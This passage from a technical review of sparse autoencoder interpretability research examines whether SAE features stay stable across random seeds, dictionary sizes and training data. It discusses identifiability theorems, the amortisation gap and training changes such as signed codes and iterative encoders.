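Questions about what latents do in general can have stable answers even when the latents themselves change. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained SAEs on small networks that solve physical equations, such as the heat equation. Across SAE seeds, matched decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.35, and 1.5% reached 0.7. Nearest neighbours among random directions would average about 0.27 in a dictionary of this size, so the agreement was barely better than chance.

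Patil and colleagues then removed single latents and measured where the network's solution changed. On average, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the space-time domain, compared with 59% of the domain for directions from principal component analysis. The changes were more localised for latents in all six equations, averaged over three separately trained networks each. The researchers conclude that the localised effect belongs to the network and does not depend on one particular dictionary.

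Their evidence for this is incomplete. They report how stable the effect is across networks trained from different seeds, but not across SAEs trained on the same network. According to the text, the variation is below 0.05 for most equations, but the table lists values between 0.11 and 0.33. The latents chosen for their link to a physical quantity were also no more localised, on average, than other latents with similar activity. The comparison with principal components therefore supports a claim about SAE latents as a group, but not about the particular latents that seem to represent a shock wave or a temperature gradient.

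## Dictionaries of different sizes and from different data

Like the seed, the size of an SAE's dictionary and the text used to collect activations are arbitrary choices. If SAEs find features that belong to the network, a larger dictionary should keep the features of a smaller one and add others. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that occur in both texts.

Feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one, seems to contradict this. In an example that Leask and colleagues cite, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. The two dictionaries alone don't show whether the network has one base64 feature, three or four.

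Leask's team asked whether any dictionary size yields canonical units, which they define as unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs, and atomicity by training another SAE on decoder vectors.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Each latent adds its own term to the reconstruction, so researchers can insert a latent from one SAE into another without retraining, which Leask and colleagues call stitching. If the inserted latent lowers the reconstruction error, it supplies something the other SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the other SAE probably represented the same thing already, and they call it a reconstruction latent. For example, if both SAEs have a latent for the unit vector d and the activation is d, the stitched SAE returns 2d, and the squared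 error rises from 0 to 1.

Researchers inserted each latent of a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents into one with 768. Latents whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the reconstruction error, and those above 0.7 tended to raise it, so they used 0.7 as the threshold between the two kinds. For two SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, the threshold was 0.4, so a cosine similarity of 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing in every network.

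In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 were novel by this rule. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

The researchers then replaced groups of latents in the smaller SAE with their counterparts in the larger one. By adding novel latents and swapping the rest, they could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 while the error fell. The swaps mainly made the codes sparser. Their effect on the error is less clear, because the researchers report in the main text that swaps lowered it on average, but in the appendix that swaps generally raised it.

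The smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete. The experiment can't show that SAEs of every size are incomplete, but the error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304.

### Breaking decoder vectors into parts

Some latents in the larger SAEs had a high cosine similarity with several latents in a smaller one. Splitting doesn't explain this, since a latent that split off from a broader one should resemble only that one. Leask and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs also combine features.

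Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. If colour and shape always have strength 1, this lowers the L1 penalty for the same reason as blending a parent with its child. It can happen even when colour and shape are completely independent, whereas a child never occurs without its parent. The larger dictionary has room for every combination, and it may then contain no latent for "blue".

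To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active per vector. It broke down the decoder vector for "Albert Einstein" into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The parts of the vector for rugby included sports, Ireland and words that start with R.

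GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of the parts and had to pick the original latent out of five. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from one of those SAEs and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

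This is good evidence that decoder vectors in large SAEs share components, but weaker evidence that the latents are merely combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. "Famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck, so whatever is specific to Einstein may be in the unexplained part. The multiple-choice test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough to choose correctly. Absorption can also add a component to a decoder vector without making the latent a combination of concepts. It may have added the capital E to the "Einstein" latent, just as it added "starts with S" to the latent for "short".

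Leask's team conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and advise researchers to try several sizes for each task. When they used single latents to detect labelled properties, such as the sentiment of a review, the best size varied between datasets. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### A theory of atomic features

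Peng and colleagues instead assume that atomic features exist and work out how SAEs of different sizes should then behave. In their model, every activation is exactly x = Az, where the dictionary A has M directions of length 1 and z has nonnegative strengths, at most K of them nonzero. They also assume the lower bound of the restricted isometry property, which ensures that different sparse codes give clearly different activations.

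Most classical uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Peng's theorem also covers rivals with other sizes and sparsities. Take a rival with m directions and at most k active at once that also reproduces every activation exactly and meets the same isometry condition. If the inputs are varied enough, then:

- if m = M and k = K, the rival is the true dictionary up to order;
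- k cannot be below K;
- if m is below M, k must be at least 2K.

A smaller dictionary can therefore be exact only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many features. For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), each appearing alone, so K = 1. A dictionary with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) is also exact, but it needs both directions to represent the third feature, so k = 2. In high-dimensional space, the increase is usually much larger. Another theorem implies that for almost every choice of true directions in 3,072 dimensions, an exact dictionary with 10% fewer directions needs at least 309 of them active on some input.

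The proof of the factor of two links each true direction to the rival directions that reconstruct it. Any group of up to 2K true directions is linearly independent, so it must be linked to at least as many rival directions. A group of K true directions spans a K-dimensional subspace that a single set of k rival directions must cover, so the group is linked to at most k rival directions in total. If k is below 2K, these two bounds are enough to pair each true direction with a different rival direction, so the rival dictionary cannot be smaller than the true one. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems, and they provide machine-checked proofs.

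The paper defines "varied enough" by a condition it calls K-richness. For every set of K features, the strengths of those features on inputs where no other feature is active must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. With K = 2, this means that the pairs of strengths can't all lie on finitely many lines through the origin. No finite dataset meets this condition when K is 2 or more, because one line through the origin for each data point is enough to cover the data. The theorem therefore assumes an idealised, infinite set of possible inputs.

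Richness also excludes the example of colours and shapes. It requires every pair of features to occur together, but no shape is both red and blue. All blue squares also have the same strengths of blueness and squareness, so they lie on one line, and the nine-latent dictionary is exact with one active latent instead of two. If the two strengths varied independently, a "blue square" latent with a fixed ratio between them would no longer be exact. So the theorem doesn't refute the argument that large SAEs learn combinations, because it assumes data on which such combinations would cause errors. Whether a network's activations are like that is an empirical question. The theorem also doesn't rule out dictionaries that are larger than the true one and have K or more active latents.

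### What a growing dictionary is guaranteed to contain

Real SAEs are never exact, and they may have far fewer latents than the network has features. Under Peng and colleagues' second main theorem, which they call the recovery principle, these SAEs recover more of the most frequent features as their dictionaries grow.

The theorem assumes that every input has exactly K active features and that their strengths vary freely between 0 and 1. No feature may always come with a particular other one. The dictionary has m directions, uses at most K at a time, and has an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, numbered from most to least frequent. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features beyond the m most frequent. The dictionary then recovers every feature with

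pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where the constant C does not depend on m or on the total number of features.

A dictionary made of the m most frequent true features makes errors only on the rarer ones, so its average error is at most K·T(m). A near-optimal dictionary can't have a much larger error. But a dictionary that fails to recover feature i has an error of at least some constant times pᵢ, so if pᵢ is large enough compared with T(m), a near-optimal dictionary must recover feature i.

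The number of features this covers depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. The condition becomes 1/i² ≥ C/m, or

i ≤ √(m/C).

The guarantee therefore covers √m features, up to a constant factor. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents and C = 1, that is 362 features, or 0.3% of the dictionary. Doubling the number of guaranteed features would require a dictionary four times as large.

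The constant in the proof is far larger than 1. For K = 8, the formulas in the appendix give a C above 10¹⁹⁰ even with the most favourable values of the other quantities, so the theorem guarantees nothing at any practical size. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak and don't think it is tight. In simulations with K = 8, their SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees. The theorem is more useful as a reason to expect a pattern than as an estimate of how many features an SAE will find.

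A third theorem covers hierarchical families of features, in which a parent always occurs with exactly one of two children, as "pet" might occur with either "cat" or "dog". If a family is frequent enough, a near-optimal dictionary has a latent that is active whenever the parent is, and one for each child. The theorem establishes when these latents are active but not their directions, because of the tie we saw with "country" and "Canada". It also assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary freely, which penalises latents that fix the ratio between them.

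### Which directions persist

Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on two text embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The researchers embedded about 90 million questions, answers and passages and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They raised k from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest. They call a direction persistent if one-to-one matching pairs it with a direction in every larger dictionary, each time with a cosine of at least 0.7.

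With 4,096 latents, about 70% of the directions persisted in all five larger dictionaries, and the shares at other sizes were lower. The table also shows results for a control in which the smaller dictionaries used k = 128, and the share of directions that reappeared in a Gemini SAE of the same size with another seed.

| Latents | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, k = 128 | Gemini, same size, other seed |
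|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

These shares are far above what the theorem would guarantee even with C = 1. With 4,096 latents, √m is 64, but 2,974 Gemini directions persisted.

Directions seem to be lost for different reasons in small and large dictionaries. At 512 latents, nearly all directions returned with another seed, but about 40% were missing from at least one larger dictionary. The missing directions must depend on dictionary size, which fits the idea that small SAEs blend features because they have too few latents. At 32,768 latents, 54.5% returned with another seed and 48.5% persisted in both larger dictionaries, so changing the size lost only slightly more directions than changing the seed.

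More frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. At the three largest dictionary sizes that allowed a comparison, the more frequent of two latents ranked higher in persistence 80% to 92% of the time. The link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. Other explanations also predict that frequency matters. Song and colleagues, for example, found a similar link between seeds and attributed it to competition for a limited number of latents.

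A persistent direction may not represent the same feature at every size. Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular, so a direction may match unrelated features in different dictionaries. A direction can also count as persistent when another dictionary contains it only as part of a blend, since an equal blend of two perpendicular features just passes the threshold for each. If a larger SAE has only "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", a smaller SAE's "pet" direction still counts as persistent, even though no latent in the larger SAE responds to all pets.

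Comparing activity on the same texts avoids part of this problem. With a required correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted at size 4,096. In simulated data that meet the theory's main assumptions, with the correct k and a stricter threshold of 0.8, the average was between 92% and 99% at every size. Many latents from the real embeddings thus persisted, but a much smaller share than in data built from atomic features.

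### Changing the training data

If SAEs recover features in order of frequency, dictionaries from two different datasets should share the features that are frequent in both. Peng's team trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections of their data. One selection contained all the datasets, one contained only those based on Wikipedia, one contained the rest, and the other two came from dividing the datasets at random. For each pair of selections, between 26% and 59% of the SAEs' directions matched.

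For comparison, the researchers ran principal component analysis on the same data. At most 15% of the principal components matched, and the median was 1%. PCA is a weak baseline here because it determines a direction precisely only if the variance along it differs clearly from the variance along the others. With thousands of components, many variances are nearly equal, so a small change in the data can rotate the corresponding directions. The comparison shows only that SAE directions are less sensitive to the data than individual principal components.

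The selections also overlap, and only two of the ten possible pairs have no data in common. The full dataset contains the other four, and the Wikipedia selection shares some datasets with each random half. However, 100% would be an unfair target, since even SAEs trained on identical data don't match completely. The seed comparisons gave 87.0% at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768, but there is no figure for 16,384, so the effects of data and seed are hard to separate.

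Experiments with 12,288-latent TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small allow a more direct comparison. A latent counted as shared if its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary was similar enough.

| What differed | Share of latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Seed only | about 55% |
| The Pile or RedPajama (two large mixed text collections) | 29% |
| OpenWebText (web pages) or RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories (synthetic stories) | 15% |
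| The Pile or TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama or TinyStories | 6% |

Changing the data thus had a much larger effect than changing the seed. The effect of the data may be even larger than measured, because the SAEs trained on different data shared a seed, and a common starting point can make dictionaries more alike. But training was probably unfinished, since only about 70% of latents matched between 100 million and 400 million training tokens, so some of the mismatch may reflect how far each run had progressed. The experiments also covered only one layer of a small network and two seeds.

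Dictionaries that share few latents can still cover much of the same activation space while dividing it differently. SAEs trained on one of the web-based datasets reconstructed activations from the others reasonably well, though with two to three times the squared error. SAEs trained on TinyStories did much worse on other text.

Because of this dependence on data, training on a narrow dataset may produce a stable set of latents that mostly reflects the dataset, which is a problem for someone who wants to know what the network represents. Under the atomic theory, these latents would be the frequent features from a longer list. But if the latents blend features that happen to occur together in the dataset, training on other data would produce different blends.

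### Parents that disappear and return

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that feature splitting is temporary. A small SAE should have one latent for a whole family of concepts, such as pets. A medium-sized SAE should have latents for "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog" but none for all pets. A large enough SAE should have separate latents for "pet", "cat" and "dog". Peng and colleagues compare the combined latents to molecules, which break up into atoms as the dictionary grows.

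They tested this on labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, cities and species. For each category, they chose the single latent that identified it best on half of the data, then measured that latent's accuracy on the other half. On average, accuracy at every level of each hierarchy was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. However, the text had to make the category relevant. For example, latents identified a city's continent reliably only if the text included a question about which continent the city was in.

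Words that start with "a" show the predicted disappearance and return. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of words that activated the best Gemini latent for the letter "a".

| Latents | k | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the medium-sized SAE, most of those words instead activated separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which contained part of the "a" direction. The largest SAE had a latent for all words starting with "a", as well as latents for the individual prefixes.

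But k increased along with the number of latents, and the larger k may be the real cause. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs k = 128 too, the parent no longer disappeared. They conclude that too strict a limit on active latents may be the main cause of feature splitting. This matches the earlier parent-child example, where a small k favoured the blend. The paper doesn't report results for an SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 32, so we don't know whether a larger dictionary alone would bring the parent back.

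The SAEs of Leask and colleagues come close to that missing test. Their GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 latents, but the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. The SAE whose latents they decomposed with the meta-SAE had 49,152 latents, of which 42 were active on average. Peng's theory would predict combinations in such an SAE, because it has many latents but can use very few at once. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since the number of active latents stayed nearly constant as the dictionaries grew in one set and increased with dictionary size in the other.

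Raising k does not always help. In the persistence tests, raising it to 128 reduced the share of persistent directions in five of the six comparisons. The theorem uses the same K for every dictionary size, so it does not directly support raising k as the dictionary grows. One plausible reason to do so is that a small dictionary contains only some of the features in a given text, so the surplus active latents have to fit whatever is left over. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that k did not have to be exact, but they have no rule for finding the right value on real data.

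### Which dictionary has the atoms?

Leask's team decomposed the decoder vectors of a large SAE into sums of directions like those in a smaller SAE, while Peng's team decomposed the decoder vectors of small SAEs into sums of directions from the largest one. Both decompositions can work at once. If c = (a + b)/√2, then c is a combination of a and b, but b = √2·c − a is also a combination of c and a. The algebra alone is not enough to determine which of the three is atomic.

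In another example from Peng's team, the larger dictionary looks cleaner. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE for Gemini responded to mathematical transforms, questions about the Transformers films and electrical transformers. The SAE with 131,072 latents had a separate latent for each meaning. But the researchers selected the example texts by hand, and they needed 17 of the larger SAE's directions to closely reconstruct the original latent's decoder vector. They call the largest SAE's directions proxy atoms because there is no guarantee that these are the true ones. An even larger SAE might split them further.

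It is also uncertain how far results on text embeddings apply to the layers of a language model. An embedding summarises a whole text for comparison with other texts, whereas an activation inside a language model belongs to one token and helps to predict the next. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next step. The GPT-2 experiments provide some evidence that directions from small dictionaries often reappear in larger ones in language models too, at least over a narrow range of sizes. For SAEs trained on OpenWebText, 89% of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 had a match in a dictionary of 12,288, as did 73% of those in a dictionary of 6,144.

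If atomic features existed, they would persist across dictionaries, but persistence could have other causes. The sparsity limit can make an SAE blend a parent feature with its child, and SAEs of several sizes can learn the same blend. Any strong pattern in the texts, such as words that often occur together, could also produce similar directions in every dictionary. Training the SAEs on embeddings from a network with random weights would help separate what the network has learned from what is already in the text. Gerasimov and colleagues ran such a control for seeds, but Peng's team compared their SAEs only with PCA and k-means clustering.

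They also compared the two embedding models. The largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs had about 11,000 latents, or 8% of each dictionary, with closely matching activity on the same texts. The matches included mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in computer code. Because the two networks were trained separately, the matches are unlikely to be an accident of SAE training. But we still can't tell from them whether "trade tariffs" is a basic unit in either network or just a frequent topic that any method of summarising the texts would pick up.

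## Same dictionary, different codes

Most comparisons so far were between decoder vectors. But researchers who use an SAE mostly look at its codes, to see which latents are active on a text and how strongly. Two SAEs with the same dictionary can produce different codes for the same text.

### Near-identifiability

Nelson and colleagues therefore include the codes in their definition of identifiability. Take two SAEs with dictionaries D and D′ and encoders f and f′, trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. The SAEs are nearly identifiable if there is a matrix Π, which reorders the latents and may flip their signs, such that

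‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ τ₁ and ‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ τ₂

for almost every input x. The same Π has to align the dictionaries and the codes. The definition sets no upper limit on the tolerances τ₁ and τ₂, so it means little unless both are small. It also covers only agreement between runs, not agreement with the truth.

Nelson's team proves that matching dictionaries don't guarantee matching codes. For k = 2, the proof uses the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, κ) and (κ, 1), with the last two rescaled to length 1. If κ = 0.75, these are the four vectors from the earlier example in which the point (1.4, 1.4) had several codes. One encoder can encode every point in the plane with the first pair of vectors, and another can use the second pair. Both give the same reconstructions, so their losses are equal. For larger k, the proof adds perpendicular directions that both encoders use in the same way.

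The theorem proves only that a bad dictionary exists, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that the theory shows SAEs are highly unstable. The dictionary in the proof is extreme because all its decoder vectors lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40, it could reconstruct only activations close to a 40-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional activation space. The alternative encoder may also need negative strengths, which an ordinary TopK SAE cannot produce. For example, writing (1, 0) in terms of the second pair takes strengths of 2.86 and −2.14.

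### An isometry condition for supports that occur

The restricted isometry property would rule out such dictionaries, but it must hold for every combination of 2k latents. With 4,096 latents and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ combinations. Nelson and colleagues relax the condition to combinations that occur in the data. For two random inputs, let S be the set of latents active on at least one of them. The relaxed condition keeps the classical bound but applies it only to codes z that use only latents in S: (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖². If δ is below 1, no combination of these latents cancels out, so two different codes that occur in the data can't produce the same activation.

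The relaxed condition still requires the absolute cosine between any two latents that are ever active to be at most δ. Both latents appear together in some S, because one input can activate the first and another input the second. A dictionary that contains both d and −d therefore fails the condition even if the two are never active on the same input.

To estimate how well a dictionary meets the condition, the researchers use the average

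(1/|S|) Σᵢ≠ⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

over the decoder vectors in S. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, this score is about 0.10. However, the theorem depends on the worst combination, which an average can hide. One pair of opposite vectors among the 80 would add only 0.025 to the score, but δ would rise to 1. The researchers also save computation by taking S to be the 2k latents that respond most strongly to a single input, instead of combining the supports of two inputs. A low score is therefore encouraging but doesn't verify the condition.

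### When good reconstruction forces agreement

The main theorem concerns two SAEs of the same size that both meet the relaxed condition with δ below 1. Both must reconstruct every input to within a small error ε, and the activations must be bounded. The theorem also requires the variety mentioned earlier, meaning that for every latent, some pair of inputs shares only that latent, and that the strengths within each support fill a region. Under these conditions, one signed reordering aligns both the dictionaries and the codes, and the remaining differences shrink to zero as ε does.

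Like Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness proof, this proof matches subspaces first and then finds individual directions where they intersect. It starts with the inputs that have support S in the first SAE. The second SAE has only finitely many supports, so at least one of them, T, must cover a sizeable share of these inputs. That share contains k inputs with sufficiently different codes. Both SAEs reconstruct these k inputs well, so the subspaces spanned by S and T must nearly coincide.

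The next step uses two supports in the first SAE that share only latent i. Their subspaces intersect along the line of dᵢ, and the relaxed condition keeps them apart elsewhere. The two matching supports in the second SAE must also share exactly one latent. If they shared none, their subspaces would be too far apart for both to pass close to dᵢ, and if they shared two, the subspaces would have a plane in common instead of a line. Latent i therefore has one partner in the second SAE. Once every latent has a partner, the two codes for an input represent nearly the same activation in nearly the same dictionary, so the relaxed condition forces the codes to be close.

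After the conference accepted the paper, Nelson's team found a gap in this proof while checking it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their original assumption guaranteed k varied codes with support S, but the inputs with those codes might not all have the same support T in the second SAE. The new assumption that strengths fill a region closes the gap. Lean has verified a version without probabilities, but the step from the new assumption to that version has only a written proof, which Lean has not verified.

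The theorem's error limit is far too strict for real SAEs. With k = 40, activations of length 1 and δ = 0, the error can be at most ζ/152, where ζ measures how different the k chosen codes are. Since ζ can't be much above 1, the error must stay below 0.7% of an activation's length. The proof's formula makes ζ smaller than 10⁻³⁰, which makes the limit far stricter. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia 160M typically have errors of about 40%, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It can still suggest which changes might help.

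### The amortisation gap

The theorem assumes that each SAE finds codes that reconstruct the inputs well. Classical sparse coding searches for a good code separately for each input, whereas an SAE uses the same one-pass encoder for all inputs. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss of accuracy compared with the best possible code.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-pass encoder can't recover every sparse code if latents outnumber dimensions and at least two can be active at once. This is because a d-dimensional activation provides only d independent readings, which also made Song's round-trip test impossible to pass exactly. The result is for the worst case, so the encoder may still be accurate on typical inputs. An encoder that makes several passes can get around the limit.

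In synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that sparse coding recovered both the codes and the dictionary about 10% better than an SAE. On GPT-2, an encoder with a hidden layer had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary SAE (0.055 against 0.061), and its latents were easier to describe (median score 0.83 against about 0.6). An iterative solver had the highest error of the three (0.070), and its latents were no easier to describe than the SAE's, though the researchers suspect they had not trained it well.

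A better solver helps only if the dictionary is good. In a synthetic-data test in *Beyond SAEs*, a solver recomputed the codes of trained SAEs without changing their dictionaries. The correlation between the codes and the true strengths rose from 0.833 to 0.975 for a ReLU SAE that had learned 3,072 true directions almost perfectly, but stayed at 0.023 for a TopK SAE that had learned almost none of 12,288 true directions.

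Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, similarly conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck. In their synthetic tests, a solver recovered the codes almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, but did not close the gap when given the SAE's dictionary. The encoder could still be partly responsible, because the decoder learns from the encoder's codes during training.

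### Three changes to the TopK SAE

Nelson and colleagues add three changes to a TopK SAE, one after another.

The first is signed codes, where the encoder keeps the k readings with the largest absolute values, including their signs, instead of the k largest readings. One latent can then represent both d and −d, so the dictionary no longer needs a separate latent for each.

They then add the score for the relaxed isometry condition to the loss, with a weight of 0.1. This penalises overlap between decoder vectors that respond to the same input. They call the result an identifiable SAE, or iSAE.

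The last change is an encoder with five steps. Starting from u = 0, each step computes

u ← AbsTopK(Ru + W(x − b)),

where AbsTopK is the signed selection rule and R is an additional learned matrix. R lets each latent correct for what the others already explain. Suppose two decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.6 and both features have strength 1. Reading along either vector gives 1.6, because 0.6 comes from the other feature. If each later step subtracts 0.6 times the other latent's previous value, the estimates are 1.6, 0.64, 1.22, 0.87 and 1.08, which approach the correct value of 1. For two latents, a single pass with the right matrix would be enough, but no such matrix exists when latents outnumber dimensions.

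The dictionary cosine in the tables below is PW-MCC. The researchers also use its one-to-one pairing to compare codes. The support overlap for an input is the number of latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in at least one. If two runs with k = 40 share 20 active latents, the overlap is 20/60, or 0.33. The code difference is the distance between the two codes divided by their average length, so strongly active latents count for more.

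The researchers also compute codes with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a solver that adds latents one at a time and readjusts all the strengths after each addition. OMP does not always find the best code, although the researchers call it an oracle.

### Almost perfect agreement on synthetic data

The synthetic data combine 4,096 true directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active per input. The table shows results for random directions. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

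| SAE | Squared error | Dictionary cosine | Support overlap | Support overlap with OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Signed codes | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Regularisation (iSAE) | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The SAE with signed codes clearly learned similar dictionaries but produced different codes. Its dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.935 between runs, but two runs typically shared only about 26 of the 40 active latents on an input. When OMP computed the codes from the same dictionaries, the runs shared about 38, so the one-pass encoder was the main cause of the mismatch. Replacing it with the five-step encoder solved the problem.

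Signed codes have a strong advantage on these data. About half of the true strengths are negative, so a TopK SAE would need 8,192 latents to cover both signs of every feature, but it had only 4,096. The data also contain no faint features. The researchers drew 4,096 Gaussian strengths for each input and kept the 40 largest in absolute value, so every active feature has a strength of at least about 2.6 standard deviations.

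Regularisation made almost no difference here, because the dictionaries already scored about as well as random directions. In a harder test with clustered true directions, it raised the support overlap from 0.393 to 0.497, although the paper reports that the SAE's codes did not benefit. Adding the five-step encoder raised the overlap to 0.873, but the isometry score worsened from 0.095 to 0.230. Because the true directions are close together, an SAE that learns them accurately probably has to score badly on isometry. On such data, the regulariser may pull the dictionary away from the true directions.

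### Lower error but less agreement on real activations

The same changes had different effects on layer 12 of Pythia 160M. The SAEs again had 4,096 latents and k = 40.

| SAE | Squared error | Dictionary cosine | Support overlap | Code difference | Support overlap with OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.350 |
| Signed codes | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.398 |
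| Regularisation (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.472 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.343 |

Signed codes alone gave the most consistent dictionaries and codes. Two runs with signed codes shared about 31 of 40 active latents, compared with 23 for TopK, but had slightly higher reconstruction error. Part of this gain could come from the matching if it ignores signs. It could then pair a TopK latent for d with one for −d, which is active on different inputs, and this would lower the overlap measured for TopK.

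Regularisation improved the isometry score from 0.183 to 0.114, close to that of random directions. It also made the OMP codes more consistent, as the theory suggests, but the SAE's own codes became less consistent.

The five-step encoder had the lowest error, but its dictionary cosine and support overlap were even lower than TopK's. However, its codes were more consistent than TopK's when measured by the code difference. Support overlap counts all active latents equally, so the five-step runs may disagree mostly about weak latents.

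On image patches from the vision model DINOv2, the five-step encoder also had the lowest error (0.191) and the lowest dictionary cosine (0.807) and support overlap (0.356). The regularised SAE with a one-pass encoder had the highest support overlap, at 0.585.

None of this had much effect on how well the Pythia latents detected labelled properties: accuracy was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four designs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes earlier work on Gemma-2-2B in which SAEs with a different iterative encoder reconstructed activations better than one-pass SAEs but were worse at detecting labelled properties.

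### Is optimisation the remaining barrier?

Nelson and colleagues infer that optimisation is the main remaining barrier for the five-step SAE. Its encoder is expressive enough to give almost perfect agreement on synthetic data, and the SAE had the lowest error on Pythia. They reason that if it can represent good codes, the remaining disagreement between runs must come from training failing to find the right solution.

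The evidence suggests that a lack of expressiveness is not the main problem. But runs can also disagree because several solutions are almost equally good, and better training would not break these ties. A more flexible encoder could even make them worse by making more dictionaries usable. The limits of a one-pass encoder may break ties, since two simple encoders with similar dictionaries may choose the same code where a solver would find several that are nearly tied.

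The OMP results fit this explanation. On synthetic data, OMP usually made the codes of different runs more consistent, but on Pythia it made them less consistent for all four designs. Nelson's team take this as a sign that training on real activations is more complicated. But OMP involves no further training, so the differences between its codes must come from the dictionaries. Either the dictionaries differ too much, or they allow several similar codes for the same activation. Poor optimisation or a tie could have produced such dictionaries.

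The SAE may also be the wrong model for the data. The SAEs trained on synthetic data had exactly one latent per true feature, but nobody knows how many features Pythia has. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 4,096 latents may be too few. If so, even the best dictionary has to leave out or blend some features, and which ones may differ between runs. Pythia's activations may also not be sparse sums of single directions. *Beyond SAEs* reports that its own method agrees less between runs on real activations than on synthetic data, and lists a larger number of concepts, very uneven frequencies and departures from the sparse linear model as possible reasons.

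Comparing the final losses of individual runs would help, but the paper reports only one error per design. A more direct test would be to train the five-step SAE on synthetic data with more features, say 40,000, while keeping 4,096 latents. If agreement then fell to the level seen on Pythia, a shortage of latents would be enough to explain the Pythia result, and there would be no need to assume that training on real activations is especially difficult.

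## Training methods meant to make runs agree

The iSAE is one of several designs meant to make runs with different seeds agree. Others restrict where decoder vectors can point, tie the encoder to the decoder, rank the latents or combine several SAEs. If such a method raises agreement, the data may be determining the features more tightly, or the method may just limit how much the runs can differ. For example, SAEs that started from identical weights and were never trained would agree perfectly.

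### Decoder vectors built from data

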